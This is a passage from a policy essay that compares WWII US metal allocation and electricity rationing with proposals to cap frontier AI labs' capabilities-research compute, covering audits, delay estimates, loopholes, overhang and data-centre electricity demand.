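Claimant agencies expected the WPB to cut their requests, so they asked for more than they needed. The office in Dayton, Ohio, that allocated aluminium for aircraft also overstated its need for shaped aluminium and then, for two quarters, did not cut aircraft schedules when it received less. David Novick, Melvin Anshen and W. C. Truppner, whose 1949 book on the wartime controls Landon-Lane and Rockoff cite, called this a "double set of books". The WPB's staff had been reviewing military programmes since 1942 and had caught supply officers trying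 to complete equipment that would have sat in storage for two years. Such reviews reduced the overstatement but could not eliminate it, because the agencies knew their own programmes better than the reviewers did.

To the board's surprise, the agencies passed on only 93 per cent of the carbon steel they received in the third quarter of 1943. Some agencies had asked for more than they needed, some had changed their programmes, and some of their contractors lacked the workers or machines to use the metal. Officials called this "attrition" and deliberately allotted more steel than they expected the mills to produce. A government that issues compute permits could face the same choice between leaving capacity idle and issuing more permits than it can honour.

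Allotments also did little to stop hoarding. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's article, allotting metal by bills of materials tended to make large stocks permanent unless somebody also controlled inventories. Steel stocks at the Maritime Commission's shipyards, measured in months of use, fell to a low in August 1943 and then rose again. The WPB could seize idle materials but seldom did. In 1944 it made seven seizures itself and approved 46 by other agencies.

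In late 1943, 85 per cent of the applications for steel came from small users and accounted for only 10 per cent of the tonnage. The board responded by simplifying the procedure in 1944, which cut applications from 210,000 to 120,000 a year and let field offices handle more than half of them.

The plan also favoured big companies. About 100 giant firms received most of the war contracts, and big industry handled the subcontracting. Under the plan, these firms also distributed the metal to their subcontractors. Many small firms failed because they could not get any. Nelson admitted that small business had not received its fair share, but argued that the board lacked the people to deal with 184,000 manufacturers and that speed came first. The historian Paul Koistinen, whom Gropman cites, thought that the plan strengthened the hold of the military and the corporate giants on the economy. The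 two views are compatible, since relying on large firms saved time by letting them make decisions that officials would otherwise have had to make.

### How much credit the plan deserves

For decades most historians treated the plan as the turning point of American war production, and the army's official history compared its launch with D-Day. Eliot Janeway, the most influential of these historians, wrote in 1951 that the plan had "flooded the fighting fronts with firepower". He credited it with the rise in munitions output from a little over $30 billion in 1942 to almost $60 billion in 1943.

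Landon-Lane and Rockoff checked this claim against monthly figures. By July 1943, when the plan became compulsory, munitions output had already reached 86 per cent of its wartime peak. Their statistical tests showed that growth in the output of most kinds of weapon sped up sharply in January 1942 and slowed from late 1943. Only ammunition sped up in between, in February 1943, before the plan was in force. In shipbuilding, output per hour of work rose about 12 per cent between July 1943 and its first peak, but long production runs probably explain most of that. Landon-Lane and Rockoff think that guaranteed profits drew firms into war work much as gold had drawn people to California in 1849. Rockoff had earlier shared the majority view and now considered it a mistake.

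Their evidence rules out Janeway's version but is weaker against the more modest claim that the plan kept output high after 1943. They answer that factories already running at a high rate could have kept it up as long as they had orders. Yet in the summer of 1942, lines that were already running stopped for lack of materials. Their better argument is that metal was no longer very scarce. Copper output peaked in June 1943, aluminium in October and steel the following March, and all three then fell because customers ordered less. Even so, the WPB regarded carbon steel as the main limit on war programmes at the start of 1944, and steel plate was so short that it needed a special quota.

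Much of the relief from shortages had come from cutting military programmes. The army's programme for 1942 fell from $62 billion in February to $31 billion in November, about what factories delivered that year. The WPB had pressed for these cuts, and the services had fought them, before the Controlled Materials Plan began. *Full Tide of War* treats the cuts as a condition for everything else, since no system of control can meet demand that is too large. The plan then gave officials a way to keep later programmes within supply.

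For AI, whether the plan could hold powerful users to a share matters more than whether it raised output. The evidence that it could is encouraging but thin, because the supply of metal was nearly sufficient for much of the plan's life. The plan faced a harder test in late 1944. In September the services had returned more than 300,000 tons of steel, and the board had set up a reserve for civilian production. Then the fighting in Europe proved heavier than expected, and military demand rose steeply. On 7 December the board ordered that, with few exceptions, nonmilitary production must not rise above the level it had authorised for that quarter. It could act quickly because it had loosened its controls without dismantling them. The government later revived the plan for defence production during the Korean War, though Time reported that civilian producers would have to scramble for whatever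 metal was left.

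## What a limit on AI computing would involve

The War Production Board could ration metal because it came from relatively few mills. The chips that train frontier AI models come from even fewer suppliers. Controlling the supply would not be enough to limit AI research, because companies can switch a chip to a different task within minutes, whereas a steel plate welded into a ship stays there. A limit would also need a continuous record of what companies do with the chips they already have.

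### The chip supply chain

Nvidia designs most of the chips that companies use for AI, and Google and Amazon design some of their own. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of the most advanced ones. These chips need a special fast memory, which comes almost entirely from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. A few cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Google and Microsoft, own much of the finished equipment and rent it to AI developers. Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing described about $800 billion of chip contracts, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026).

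Sastry, Heim and Belfield (2024) set out the case for governing AI through computing hardware. Officials can detect large data centres, count chips and restrict their supply, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) likewise describes compute as measurable and concentrated in a few companies.

The comparison with the mills has limits, because American mills had to obey the WPB, while TSMC does most of its manufacturing in Taiwan. Washington has some influence over TSMC through export rules on American designs and equipment, but a strict system of allotments would need the cooperation of Taiwan's government. The mills also had little reason to favour one tank builder over another, whereas the cloud companies do favour some AI developers. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) points out that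 Anthropic earns more than 40 per cent of its revenue through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic also buys compute from them, though its filing did not say how much it pays each one. A cloud company that had to enforce a limit would therefore have to restrict one of its best customers.

Suppose a company controls one million chips, which supply 8.76 billion chip-hours if they run all year. Under a system modelled on the Controlled Materials Plan, a government agency could allot it 1.31 billion chip-hours, or 15 per cent, for capabilities research. The company would divide those hours among its own projects, as the army divided its steel between tanks and trucks, so officials would not have to approve individual experiments. Cloud providers would run a research job only if it carried an allotment number.

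The hard part is deciding which jobs are research, because counting chips as they leave the factory shows how much compute a company has but not what the company uses it for.

### Logs, audits and a cap

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has published a plan for recording how companies use their AI chips. Under the plan, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), each company would log every job with its chip-hours, the type of chip, the model and data involved, and the person, customer or AI agent that started it. AI tools and human reviewers would then sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else. Because companies own several kinds of chip, they would convert the hours into a common unit, such as the hours Nvidia's H100 chip would need for the same work.

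The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. Once the totals were trustworthy, the company could limit the share going to capabilities research, either voluntarily or under a law. Dean and Larsen illustrate the change with these figures.

| Use of compute | Without a limit | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
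| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer work that later feeds training | 2% | 1% |
| Programs that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The company in the example keeps all its chips and saves no electricity. It has more than two and a half times as much compute for customers as before, which offsets some of the loss if enough of them will pay. The car makers of 1941 did not have this advantage, because their quotas cut the number of cars they could make.

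The starting figures are plausible. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, and Downing reports that most of it went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, gives the company's own snapshot. Safety work took about 6 per cent of its research compute in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). In the table, research that does not advance capabilities also takes about 6 per cent of all research (4 points out of 68). One week at one company is limited evidence, but it shows that a developer can produce such a number. Auditors would also have existing work to build on. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) reports that Anthropic,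 which Amodei runs, has begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to an employee's.

Dean and Larsen concede that their basic audit would not work against a company determined to cheat. They think extra measures could keep the error near 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of a company's total compute, one that reports using 15 per cent for capabilities research might be using 21 per cent.

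They would also publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects from outside capabilities research, drawn at random in proportion to their compute. If a tenth of that compute were disguised capabilities research, a sample of 30 would include at least one disguised project 96 per cent of the time. If the share were a fiftieth, the chance would be 45 per cent for each of the 26 reports a year. Someone would still have to recognise the disguise from the company's own description, so Dean and Larsen want the reports to carry legal liability, first under California's existing law on frontier AI and later in companies' financial filings.

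### How long a cap would delay research

Let s0 be the share of compute that a company gives to capabilities research before the limit and s1 the share afterwards. Let r be the factor by which its total compute multiplies each year. Research compute falls at once by the factor s0/s1, then grows with the total. It regains its old level after d years, when

s1 × r^d = s0, so d = ln(s0/s1) / ln(r).

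Cutting the research share of computing from 64 to 15 per cent divides research compute by 4.27. If the company's total compute triples every year, its research compute returns to the earlier level in about 1.3 years, because 3 to the power 1.32 is 4.27. If the total doubles every year, this takes 2.1 years. The table gives the delay in years for other caps, starting from 64 per cent.

| Cap on capabilities research | r = 2 | r = 3 | r = 4 |
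|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 15% | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 2.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 5% | 3.7 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

Recent growth suggests that the right-hand columns are the relevant ones. Josh You of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, finds in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending is tripling annually. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Compute probably grows somewhat faster than spending because newer chips do more computation per dollar.

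Growth in computing may slow, which would lengthen the delay. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that larger expansions take longer to build. It adds that companies could keep expanding their training runs fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their existing computing power. A cap on that share would prevent this.

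The delay happens only once. After the cut, research compute again multiplies by r every year, so it stays d years behind its old path. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) reaches a compatible result with a model of the length of task that AI can complete, in which halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of task length. A cap on the share does not change the growth rate of compute.

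A percentage cap on research compute would have to tighten continually to slow later growth. If total compute triples every year, holding research compute level means lowering a 15 per cent cap to 5 per cent after one year and to 1.7 per cent after two. A fixed ceiling on research chip-hours would do this automatically. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a June 2026 essay, proposes such a hard cap and a progressive tax. The largest companies would lose most under a fixed ceiling, whereas an equal percentage cap would roughly preserve companies' ranking, as the equal cut in car output did in April 1941. That probably makes the percentage cap easier to agree on and the fixed ceiling more effective.

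The proposal's estimate is close to the formula's answer. On the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They use that term for a period in which AI systems that do AI research improve their successors faster and faster. The formula measures something simpler, the level of research compute, so the agreement is only a rough check.

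One reason to estimate less than 1.3 years is that research accumulates. A company that had been tripling its research compute every year would keep its earlier work when the cap began. Measured by all the research chip-hours it had ever used, it would be about eight months behind its old path after one year and about a year behind after two. It would fall the full 1.3 years behind only later.

If total compute stopped growing (r = 1), as it might in a severe shortage of chips or electricity, research compute would never recover from the cut, so the formula gives no finite delay. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that with hardware frozen, cutting research compute to a tenth would make progress about six times slower, with a likely range of 3.5 to 8. The slowdown is smaller than tenfold because better software partly compensates. In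 this model the slowdown is a fixed power of the cut, so cutting research compute by a factor of 4.27 would make progress about three times slower for as long as the freeze lasted.

The time gained may also come too early to be most useful. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* acknowledged that a constant share gains most of its extra time at relatively low capability levels, while time is worth more later, when the risks are greater and AI systems could help with safety research. IFP, a Washington think tank, would instead set thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research and shift compute and staff away from that research only once a company crossed a threshold. The delay would then come when it is worth more, but somebody would have to notice the crossing in time. Larsen and Dean themselves think one year is probably not enough to prevent a disaster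 and want governments to use it to prepare something more durable.

American companies might worry that a cap would let China take the lead. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts American AI compute at about nine times China's. If American companies used 15 per cent of theirs for capabilities research and Chinese companies used 64 per cent, the Americans would still have about twice as much research compute. However, the American compute is divided among companies, and China could pool its own.

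### Research that escapes the cap

Some work, such as training a model to follow instructions more reliably, makes a model both safer and more capable. Dean and Larsen count any job that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also helps safety. This closes a loophole, but a company near its cap would have to choose between this kind of safety work and its next model.

The AI Futures Project had suggested another approach in August. Companies would give at least 70 per cent of their compute to customers and at least 25 per cent to safety research whose results and code they published, with limited exceptions. A company that slipped capabilities research into the published share would pay for the compute and give the findings to its rivals. But a company might also keep its best models and methods out of the safety research, making it less relevant.

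Even so, the project assumed that the safety work would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5 per cent of compute on them directly. That assumption raises the effective share from 5 per cent to 10 and, at r = 3, shortens the delay from 2.3 years to 1.7.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, raises a more basic doubt about cutting capabilities research at all. Gan, an economist, models a company that divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers, under a regulator who limits how much service customers may lose. If a catastrophe has a 75 per cent probability at full speed, taking extra safety compute from customers, most of it early on, lowers that to 51 per cent. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research lowered it by less than one further percentage point. On these assumptions, a compulsory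 share for safety would achieve nearly everything that a cap could. The result depends mainly on the assumption that more safety compute reliably produces knowledge that lowers the risk. People who want a slowdown often doubt this, since they want time for laws and institutions as well as for experiments.

Companies could also do research on compute that the auditor never sees. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) distinguishes checking that the visible chips do what the company claims from checking that there are no others. The concentrated supply chain helps with the second check, because an auditor could compare a company's declared chips with its suppliers' deliveries. It helps less when the chips belong to someone else, as when a developer pays a start-up to generate training data on the start-up's own chips. The AI Futures Project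 would have companies promise not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data, and would rely on auditors, whistleblowers and heavy penalties to enforce the promise.

A California bill, SB 27, would put a cap of this kind into law, at a percentage not yet set. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, support the bill but find much the same gap. Start-ups could do research with a large developer's models without adding to the developer's total. Independent checks on the published compute figures would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the cap takes effect.

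A company could also use the common unit to get around the cap. Suppose the official conversion counts one new chip as two old ones, which is right for serving customers, but a new chip does the work of three old ones in research. A company with 200 of each has 600 official units, so a 15 per cent cap allows it 90 for research. It can use 90 old chips or 45 new ones, and the 45 new ones do the research of 135 old ones. The reported share is 15 per cent either way. SB 27 would let each developer choose how to measure its compute, and Lifland and colleagues warn that developers with the widest mix of chips would have the most room to exploit the conversion. Dean and Larsen propose publishing the conversion ratios, so that outsiders could at least see which choices a company had made.

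### Algorithms that need less compute

A cap limits chip-hours, but better software lets each chip-hour achieve more every year. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* estimates that software currently improves perhaps tenfold a year, so training that took ten chip-hours last year takes one now. The cap slows this improvement, because researchers find better methods by running experiments on chips, but does not stop it.

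Rules that apply only above a fixed amount of training compute have a greater problem, which is that smaller models keep improving. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) cites an American export rule that applied at 10^26 operations, the individual calculations that a chip performs. SB 27 exempts models trained with less than 10^25. Lifland and colleagues fear that companies could do their research with smaller models, because a new model below that threshold can probably beat larger models several months old. Wartime officials did not have this problem with steel, because a ton of it was no more useful in 1944 than it had been earlier in the war.

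One response is to add a deployment lag, under which a company could use only models at least several months old for its own AI research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), elifland and romeo judge that a cap slows progress immediately and a lag slows it more in the long run, and they would ideally have both. The policy writer Anton Leicht is more sceptical of limits on compute alone. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), Leicht writes that these limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree on, but that they are fairly easy to game. Leicht would combine them with safety standards that a company must meet before going further and with direct limits on the speed of progress.

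### When the limit ends

A company under a cap keeps buying chips, and it can turn them to research when the cap ends. Suppose research is capped at 15 per cent of a company's compute for two years, while its total compute triples annually. The company ends up with nine times the compute it started with. If research then returns to a 64 per cent share, its compute rises more than fourfold, to the level it would have had without the cap. By this simple count, the company's accumulated research is about a year behind where it would have been when the cap ends, and less than three months behind after another year at full speed.

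People who study AI policy call such a build-up an overhang. The nearest wartime parallel is the end of price control, when the price index rose nearly 6 per cent in one month. It is less clear whether a technology would advance as suddenly. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searched several hundred graphs of technical progress for rapid catching up after a pause imposed from outside, and found no good example.

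The closest case was the land speed record, which stopped rising in 1939 because of the war. Engines kept improving, and military aircraft began to use jets. Private buyers could not easily obtain jet engines until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, starting two years of very rapid progress, but even then the record did not quite return to its old trend.

AI Impacts gives several reasons why catching up is rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely, investors and skilled workers move elsewhere, and suppliers improve the key input more slowly once they lose a large customer. The last two reasons are much weaker for a cap that lets companies keep earning money from existing models, because they would keep their staff and go on ordering chips to serve customers. The lack of precedents for catching up is therefore only mildly reassuring.

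Companies also need time to put a sudden supply of compute to use. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* notes that a very large training run goes better when the company has done one a tenth of the size a year before. It suggests raising a ceiling gradually instead of removing it on a set date. If the cap in the example rose steadily from 15 to 64 per cent over two years, research compute would grow about sixfold a year, twice as fast as normal but without a sudden jump. The AI Futures Project worries most about long international agreements, under which much more unused capacity would build up.

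### Why efficiency alone saves nothing

Better chips and algorithms let a company do the same research with less compute, but competition pushes companies to use the savings for more research. Suppose two rivals each use 80 megawatts for training, and a new method halves the electricity needed for a given amount of research. If both kept their research constant, they would use 80 megawatts between them instead of 160. But if only one did so, the other could do twice as much research as its rival by continuing to use 80 megawatts. Neither can safely assume that the other will hold back, so both continue to use 80 megawatts. Their combined electricity use and their ranking stay the same, while both do research twice as fast.

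The spending figures fit this account. If software improves tenfold a year, Anthropic could have repeated the previous year's research with about a tenth of the compute. Instead, its compute spending quadrupled. Some of the increase came from customers, who also use more when each answer costs less, but most of the spending was on research.

Efficiency was useful in the war because a separate limit fixed how much material each manufacturer could use. A tank builder that found a way to use less steel could build more tanks from its allotment, but could not get more steel. AI companies have no such limit on computing. A cap set as a percentage of a company's computing capacity does not create one, because the number of chip-hours it permits grows with every chip the company buys.

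### The objection from intrusive powers

Critics of strict controls on chips object that they would require powers that a free country should not give its government. Chips differ from uranium, which supporters of the controls often compare them with. Uranium in bulk has two main uses, bombs and electricity, and a government can monitor the fuel without monitoring the people who use the electricity. AI chips do an enormous range of lawful work, and finding dangerous uses means looking at what people do with them. An agency with that access, and with power over a resource that much of the economy needs, could favour its friends, punish its opponents or spy on customers. Critics fear this most where democracy is already weakening, because a government could use the controls to keep itself in power.

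The wartime controls partly support the objection, since the pleasure-driving ban intruded on private life and the allocation of metal favoured the largest firms. But Americans knew the controls were for the war, and most ended within about a year and a half after it did. A limit meant to hold until AI is safe has no comparable end point.

Supporters of a domestic cap on a few large companies argue that it needs much less government power than control of every chip. SB 27's cap would apply only to developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier research. The AI Futures Project argues that a compute rule is also harder to abuse than a judgement about risk, because one percentage applies to every company and an official cannot use it to single out a disfavoured one. If a company bribed officials to overlook a breach, someone could check the figure in the log, whereas bias in a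 risk assessment is difficult to prove.

This is a good answer for auditors inside a handful of companies, though even they would see a great deal, because the log that Dean and Larsen describe includes the text of customers' exchanges, except where the company has agreed not to keep it. The AI Futures Project suggests giving some of the auditing to AI systems, whose memory the company could wipe afterwards.

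Inspecting only large companies becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If smaller companies can soon do dangerous research on fewer chips, a government will have to inspect them too or accept that the limit no longer works. An agreement between rival governments would require more intrusive checks from the start, because neither would trust the other's auditors. The AI Futures Project expects such an agreement to need monitoring equipment inside data centres.

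## Saving electricity, in 1945 and in the data-centre boom

Electricity is easier to limit than chip-hours, because power companies already meter every customer. The American government tried to save electricity during the war, first by request and then by order. Both efforts mainly targeted lighting, and officials cared less about the electricity than about the coal used to generate it.

### The voluntary programme of 1943

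On 6 July 1943 the WPB decided to sponsor a voluntary campaign to save fuel, electricity, water and transport. It asked the industries that sold these things to run the campaign, so electricity companies had to persuade their customers to buy less. Pacific Power & Light set out the terms in an advertisement in the Heppner Gazette-Times (1943), an Oregon newspaper. Shops were to turn off advertising signs and window lights by day and light them for no more than two hours at night, ending by 10 p.m. Outdoor decorative lighting was to stop. Households only had to avoid waste, and factories were to economise where this would not reduce output.

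Even according to the advertisement, electricity was plentiful. Power stations could produce about a quarter more than the country had needed in its busiest hour the previous winter. The campaign was meant to save the coal, railway wagons, workers and scarce metals used to supply electricity and replace worn-out equipment.

The public was harder to persuade of this than of a visible shortage. In its plan for water utilities that July, the War Production Board acknowledged that people responded to campaigns less readily than they had two or three years before. Officials later relaxed the two-hour limit and let shops light signs and windows from dusk until 10 p.m., according to Utah Power & Light's *Sign and Show Window Lighting Period*. J. A. Krug, who ran the board's Office of War Utilities, also asked Americans to limit Christmas lights to trees inside their homes, a newspaper reported under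 the headline *War Board Urges Elimination Of Christmas Lighting*.

There is no known figure for the electricity the campaign saved. Its appeal to save fuel began to fail in the spring of 1944, partly because people did not understand why it was needed and partly because users who competed with one another stopped complying. The electricity companies had less reason to give up, because most had a local monopoly and no rival could take the sales they lost.

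### The brownout of 1945

Coal output fell sharply in December 1944, during an unusually cold winter. In mid-January James Byrnes, the director of war mobilisation, called for an end to nonessential lighting and trains and for indoor temperatures of no more than 68°F. The measures were supposed to save 2 million tons of coal in a year, but some industry officials expected far less, according to La Crosse Public Library Archives' *Blackouts and Brownouts*.

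The WPB restricted lighting through Utilities Order U-9, which took effect on 1 February and became known as the brownout. The order, printed in the Federal Register (1945), banned the use of electricity for outdoor advertising and decoration, and for shop windows unless their lamps were needed to light the interior. It also banned most outdoor signs, although doctors and hotels could keep one of up to 60 watts. The order did not cover homes, factories or the insides of shops. A power company could apply for an exemption for its area if the ban would save no scarce fuel there, as might be the case where dams supplied the electricity.

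Power companies did much of the enforcement. They had to tell customers about the ban, warn those they knew were breaking it, and report those who persisted. The WPB could then order the company to disconnect the offender, and wilful violators could be fined or imprisoned. But the penalties could be light. The owner of a Bronx furniture shop paid $2 for keeping six lamps lit in the window.

Accounts of compliance conflict. An electrical inspector in Elizabeth, New Jersey, called the first night there "disgraceful". Edward Falck, who then ran the Office of War Utilities, said that the 5 million customers affected had cooperated almost completely. Falck had an interest in saying so, but widespread evasion would have been hard to hide for long because anyone walking down a shopping street could see who was breaking the rules.

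The government lifted the brownout on 8 May, after Germany's defeat, and Falck claimed that it had saved 500,000 tons of coal. Power companies burned almost 75 million tons in 1945, or about 20 million in the 14 weeks of the order, so the claimed saving was about 2.5 per cent. This is physically possible, since at a pound or a little more of coal per kilowatt-hour it equals roughly 2 kilowatt-hours a day for each customer, which a shop could save by switching off 500 watts of lamps for four hours.

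Even so, the figure is probably too high. It could be right only if nearly everyone complied, and over a full year it would come to 1.9 million tons, almost the whole combined target for lighting, heating and trains. The evenings were also getting lighter while the order was in force, so there was less lighting to save.

### War time and the busiest hour

From 9 February 1942 the whole country kept its clocks an hour ahead all year, an arrangement called war time. Before the change, officials expected it to save 736 million kilowatt-hours a year, according to Time's *Daylight Saving* (1942), or about half of 1 per cent of the electricity produced in 1940. The Department of Energy's *Impact of Extended Daylight Saving* found that a longer summer-time period, which took effect in 2007, saved 0.5 per cent of electricity on each extra day. Homes in 2007 used electricity very differently, so the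 similar percentages may be a coincidence.

War time had a greater effect on peak demand. Demand peaked in the evening, when people turned on their lights, and moving the clocks forward meant that more workplaces had closed by then. Kroneberg (1945) estimated that the change had cut peak demand in the Pacific south-west by about 10 per cent, but warned that nobody could measure the effect accurately. It may have avoided the need for 250,000 kilowatts of new power stations in the region. The WPB kept war time despite pressure to end it, because it thought a return to standard time would require about a million kilowatts of new generating capacity nationwide and an extra million tons of coal a year.

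Peak demand determines how many power stations and lines a country needs, while total use determines how much fuel it burns. Suppose a data centre draws 200 megawatts around the clock. If it halves its load during the 80 tightest hours of the year, the grid needs 100 megawatts less capacity, and the data centre gives up less than half a per cent of its annual electricity. If it instead uses 5 per cent less all year, it saves eleven times as much electricity but frees only 10 megawatts at the peak.

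### How much electricity data centres may use

Data centres now use about 4.5 per cent of American electricity (Marshall, 2026, *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*). Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026) estimates 11.8 per cent by 2030, with a range of 9.5 to 15.3, based on expected shipments of computing equipment. EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, starts instead from the projects that developers have announced, and its *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) gives a range of 9 to 17 per cent. Most of the spread comes from different guesses about how many of these projects will be running by 2030.

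| EPRI scenario for 2030 | Projects under construction | In advanced planning | In early planning | Share of US electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Most | 25% | None | 9% |
| Medium | All | 75% | 10% | 13% |
| High | All | All | 30% | 17% |

The forecasts have been rising quickly. EPRI's new figures are about 60 per cent above those it published in 2024. The research firm BloombergNEF expects data centres to need 194 gigawatts by 2035, 83 per cent more than it forecast in December 2025 (TechSpot, *Data centers on track to consume 20% of US power by 2035*, 2026). In July 2026, a BloombergNEF model based on chips gave 207 gigawatts by 2033 (Walton, *BNEF chip-based model pegs US data center demand at 207 GW*, 2026). Anyone setting a limit as a share of forecast demand would have to choose among forecasts that change this much within months.

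The International Energy Agency expects American electricity demand to rise by only 2 per cent a year to 2030, with data centres accounting for about half of the increase, according to Axios' *Data centers dominate rising U.S. power demand growth* (2026). Electricity output grew much faster in wartime, rising by about three-quarters between 1939 and 1944. In the Pacific south-west, sales nearly doubled while generating capacity grew by only a quarter, largely because the power companies agreed to run their separate systems as one.

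The strain is local. Data centres already use about 25 per cent of Virginia's electricity, and EPRI projects 39 to 57 per cent by 2030, according to the American Public Power Association. Virginia might therefore already have reached Ben Hunt's proposed cap of 10 per cent of a state's generating capacity, though Hunt thought no state had. *445 GW — mainly solar, storage — to come online by 2030* (Howland, 2026) reports that the consulting firm ICF finds no spare capacity for growth beyond 2027 in Texas or in the region run by PJM Interconnection, which includes Virginia.

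### Whether data centres raise household bills

PJM manages the grid and the wholesale power market for 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C. It holds auctions up to three years in advance that pay power plant owners to be available, and customers cover the cost through their bills. Its demand forecast therefore affects prices before a new data centre uses any electricity.

Sofi (2026), in *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout*, reports an estimate by PJM's independent market monitor of how much data centres added to the cost of the 2027–28 auction. The auction cost $16.4 billion, and would have cost $6.5 billion less without any data centres in the forecast. That is about $97 for each person in the region, although businesses pay part of it. Data centres that were not yet operating accounted for $6.2 billion of the difference. The calculation largely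 assumes the same supply of power in both cases. Regulators had also set a maximum and a minimum price for the auction, and the minimum reduced the measured effect of the data centres.

Crampes and Estache (2026), in *On the predictability of the effects of data centers electricity demand shocks*, explain why existing customers lose at first when data centres raise electricity demand. In their model, people who use q units will pay a − bq for another unit. Each unit costs c in fuel and r in plant, so the price settles at c + r. If a is 30 cents, b is 0.2, c is 4 cents and r is 6 cents, the price is 10 cents and existing customers use 100 megawatts.

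If a data centre now takes 20 megawatts at any price, a simpler assumption than Crampes and Estache make, existing customers are left with 80 megawatts until someone builds another plant. The price that cuts their demand to 80 is 30 − 0.2 × 80 = 14 cents. Once there are 20 more megawatts of plant, the price returns to 10 cents. Crampes and Estache conclude that existing customers recover their losses only if the data centre finances its own capacity and lacks excessive bargaining power. Their model leaves out transmission lines, which are a large part of the dispute over who pays.

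Crampes and Estache also cite a study that found data centres had raised wholesale prices in Virginia by about 7 per cent. Wholesale power is only part of a household's bill, so the bill would have risen by a smaller percentage.

Phenomenal World's *Governing the Grid* (2026) accepts that data centres push up prices but puts more blame on private utilities and on decades of failure to plan the grid. Household rates at investor-owned utilities rose 93 per cent between 2000 and 2024, but consumer prices in general rose by about 80 per cent. Publicly owned utilities had lower rates in every one of those years, which is better evidence against the private ones. The Climate Leadership Council's *Alarm check* (2026) also describes AI as only one cause of rising demand, which fits the International Energy Agency's estimate that about half the growth has other causes.

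A large new customer can lower other people's bills. If a town's lines cost $100 million a year and carry a billion kilowatt-hours, each kilowatt-hour must cover 10 cents of that cost. A data centre that uses another 250 million and pays the same rate reduces this to 8 cents. Utilities once courted aluminium smelters for a similar reason, since steady demand justified large investments. But the saving depends on the lines and plants having spare capacity. Data centres may therefore lower bills in some places and raise them in others, and in PJM's region the case that they raise bills is stronger.

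### Pledges, contracts and a moratorium

On 4 March 2026 Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge. They promised to build, bring or buy the power they need and to pay the full cost of the infrastructure that serves them. It will be hard to tell whether they keep the promise until the federal Energy Information Administration carries out a planned compulsory survey. The pledge would also be awkward to enforce, because federal regulators oversee wholesale power while the states oversee most of what customers pay.

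The pledge may protect households, but it gives the companies little reason to slow down. Capacity for a 100-megawatt data centre costs about $12 million a year at the maximum price in PJM's auction, $333.44 per megawatt per day. New plants and lines would cost more, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that opening such a data centre a year late would lose about $550 million. Companies therefore have a strong incentive to pay if it gets them connected sooner.

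Binding contracts do more to discourage speculative projects. Developers had asked American Electric Power's Ohio utility for more than 30,000 megawatts. When the utility made them pay for formal studies, about 13,000 remained, and when it required collateral and binding agreements, they signed for 5,642. Another 12,219 megawatts were already under contract. Army and navy officials had overstated their need for steel in much the same way, and a fee for each request might have restrained them too. However, an Ohio manufacturers' group complains that the utility did not lower its forecast to PJM accordingly.

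Pennsylvania and PJM have since moved in the same direction. On 18 August Governor Josh Shapiro ordered data-centre developers to make binding commitments to pay for the infrastructure their projects need, and took data centres out of the state's fast-track permit scheme. Five days earlier PJM had proposed to stop buying capacity for large new users that bring no new supply, starting with the auction for 2029–30. Those users could use an interim service instead.

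Agreements to cut use at peak times address the shortage more directly. A Texas law of 2025, Senate Bill 6, requires new users of 75 megawatts or more to accept disconnection when the grid operator orders emergency cuts. Other arrangements, known as demand response, reward customers for using less when supply is tight, and ICF suggests them as one way to meet rising demand. An AI company would lose little computing under such agreements. In the earlier example, halving the load for 80 hours loses the equivalent of 40 hours at full power. Even if the company took the whole cut from capabilities research, and research normally used 64 per cent of its compute, it would lose less than 1 per cent of its research for the year.

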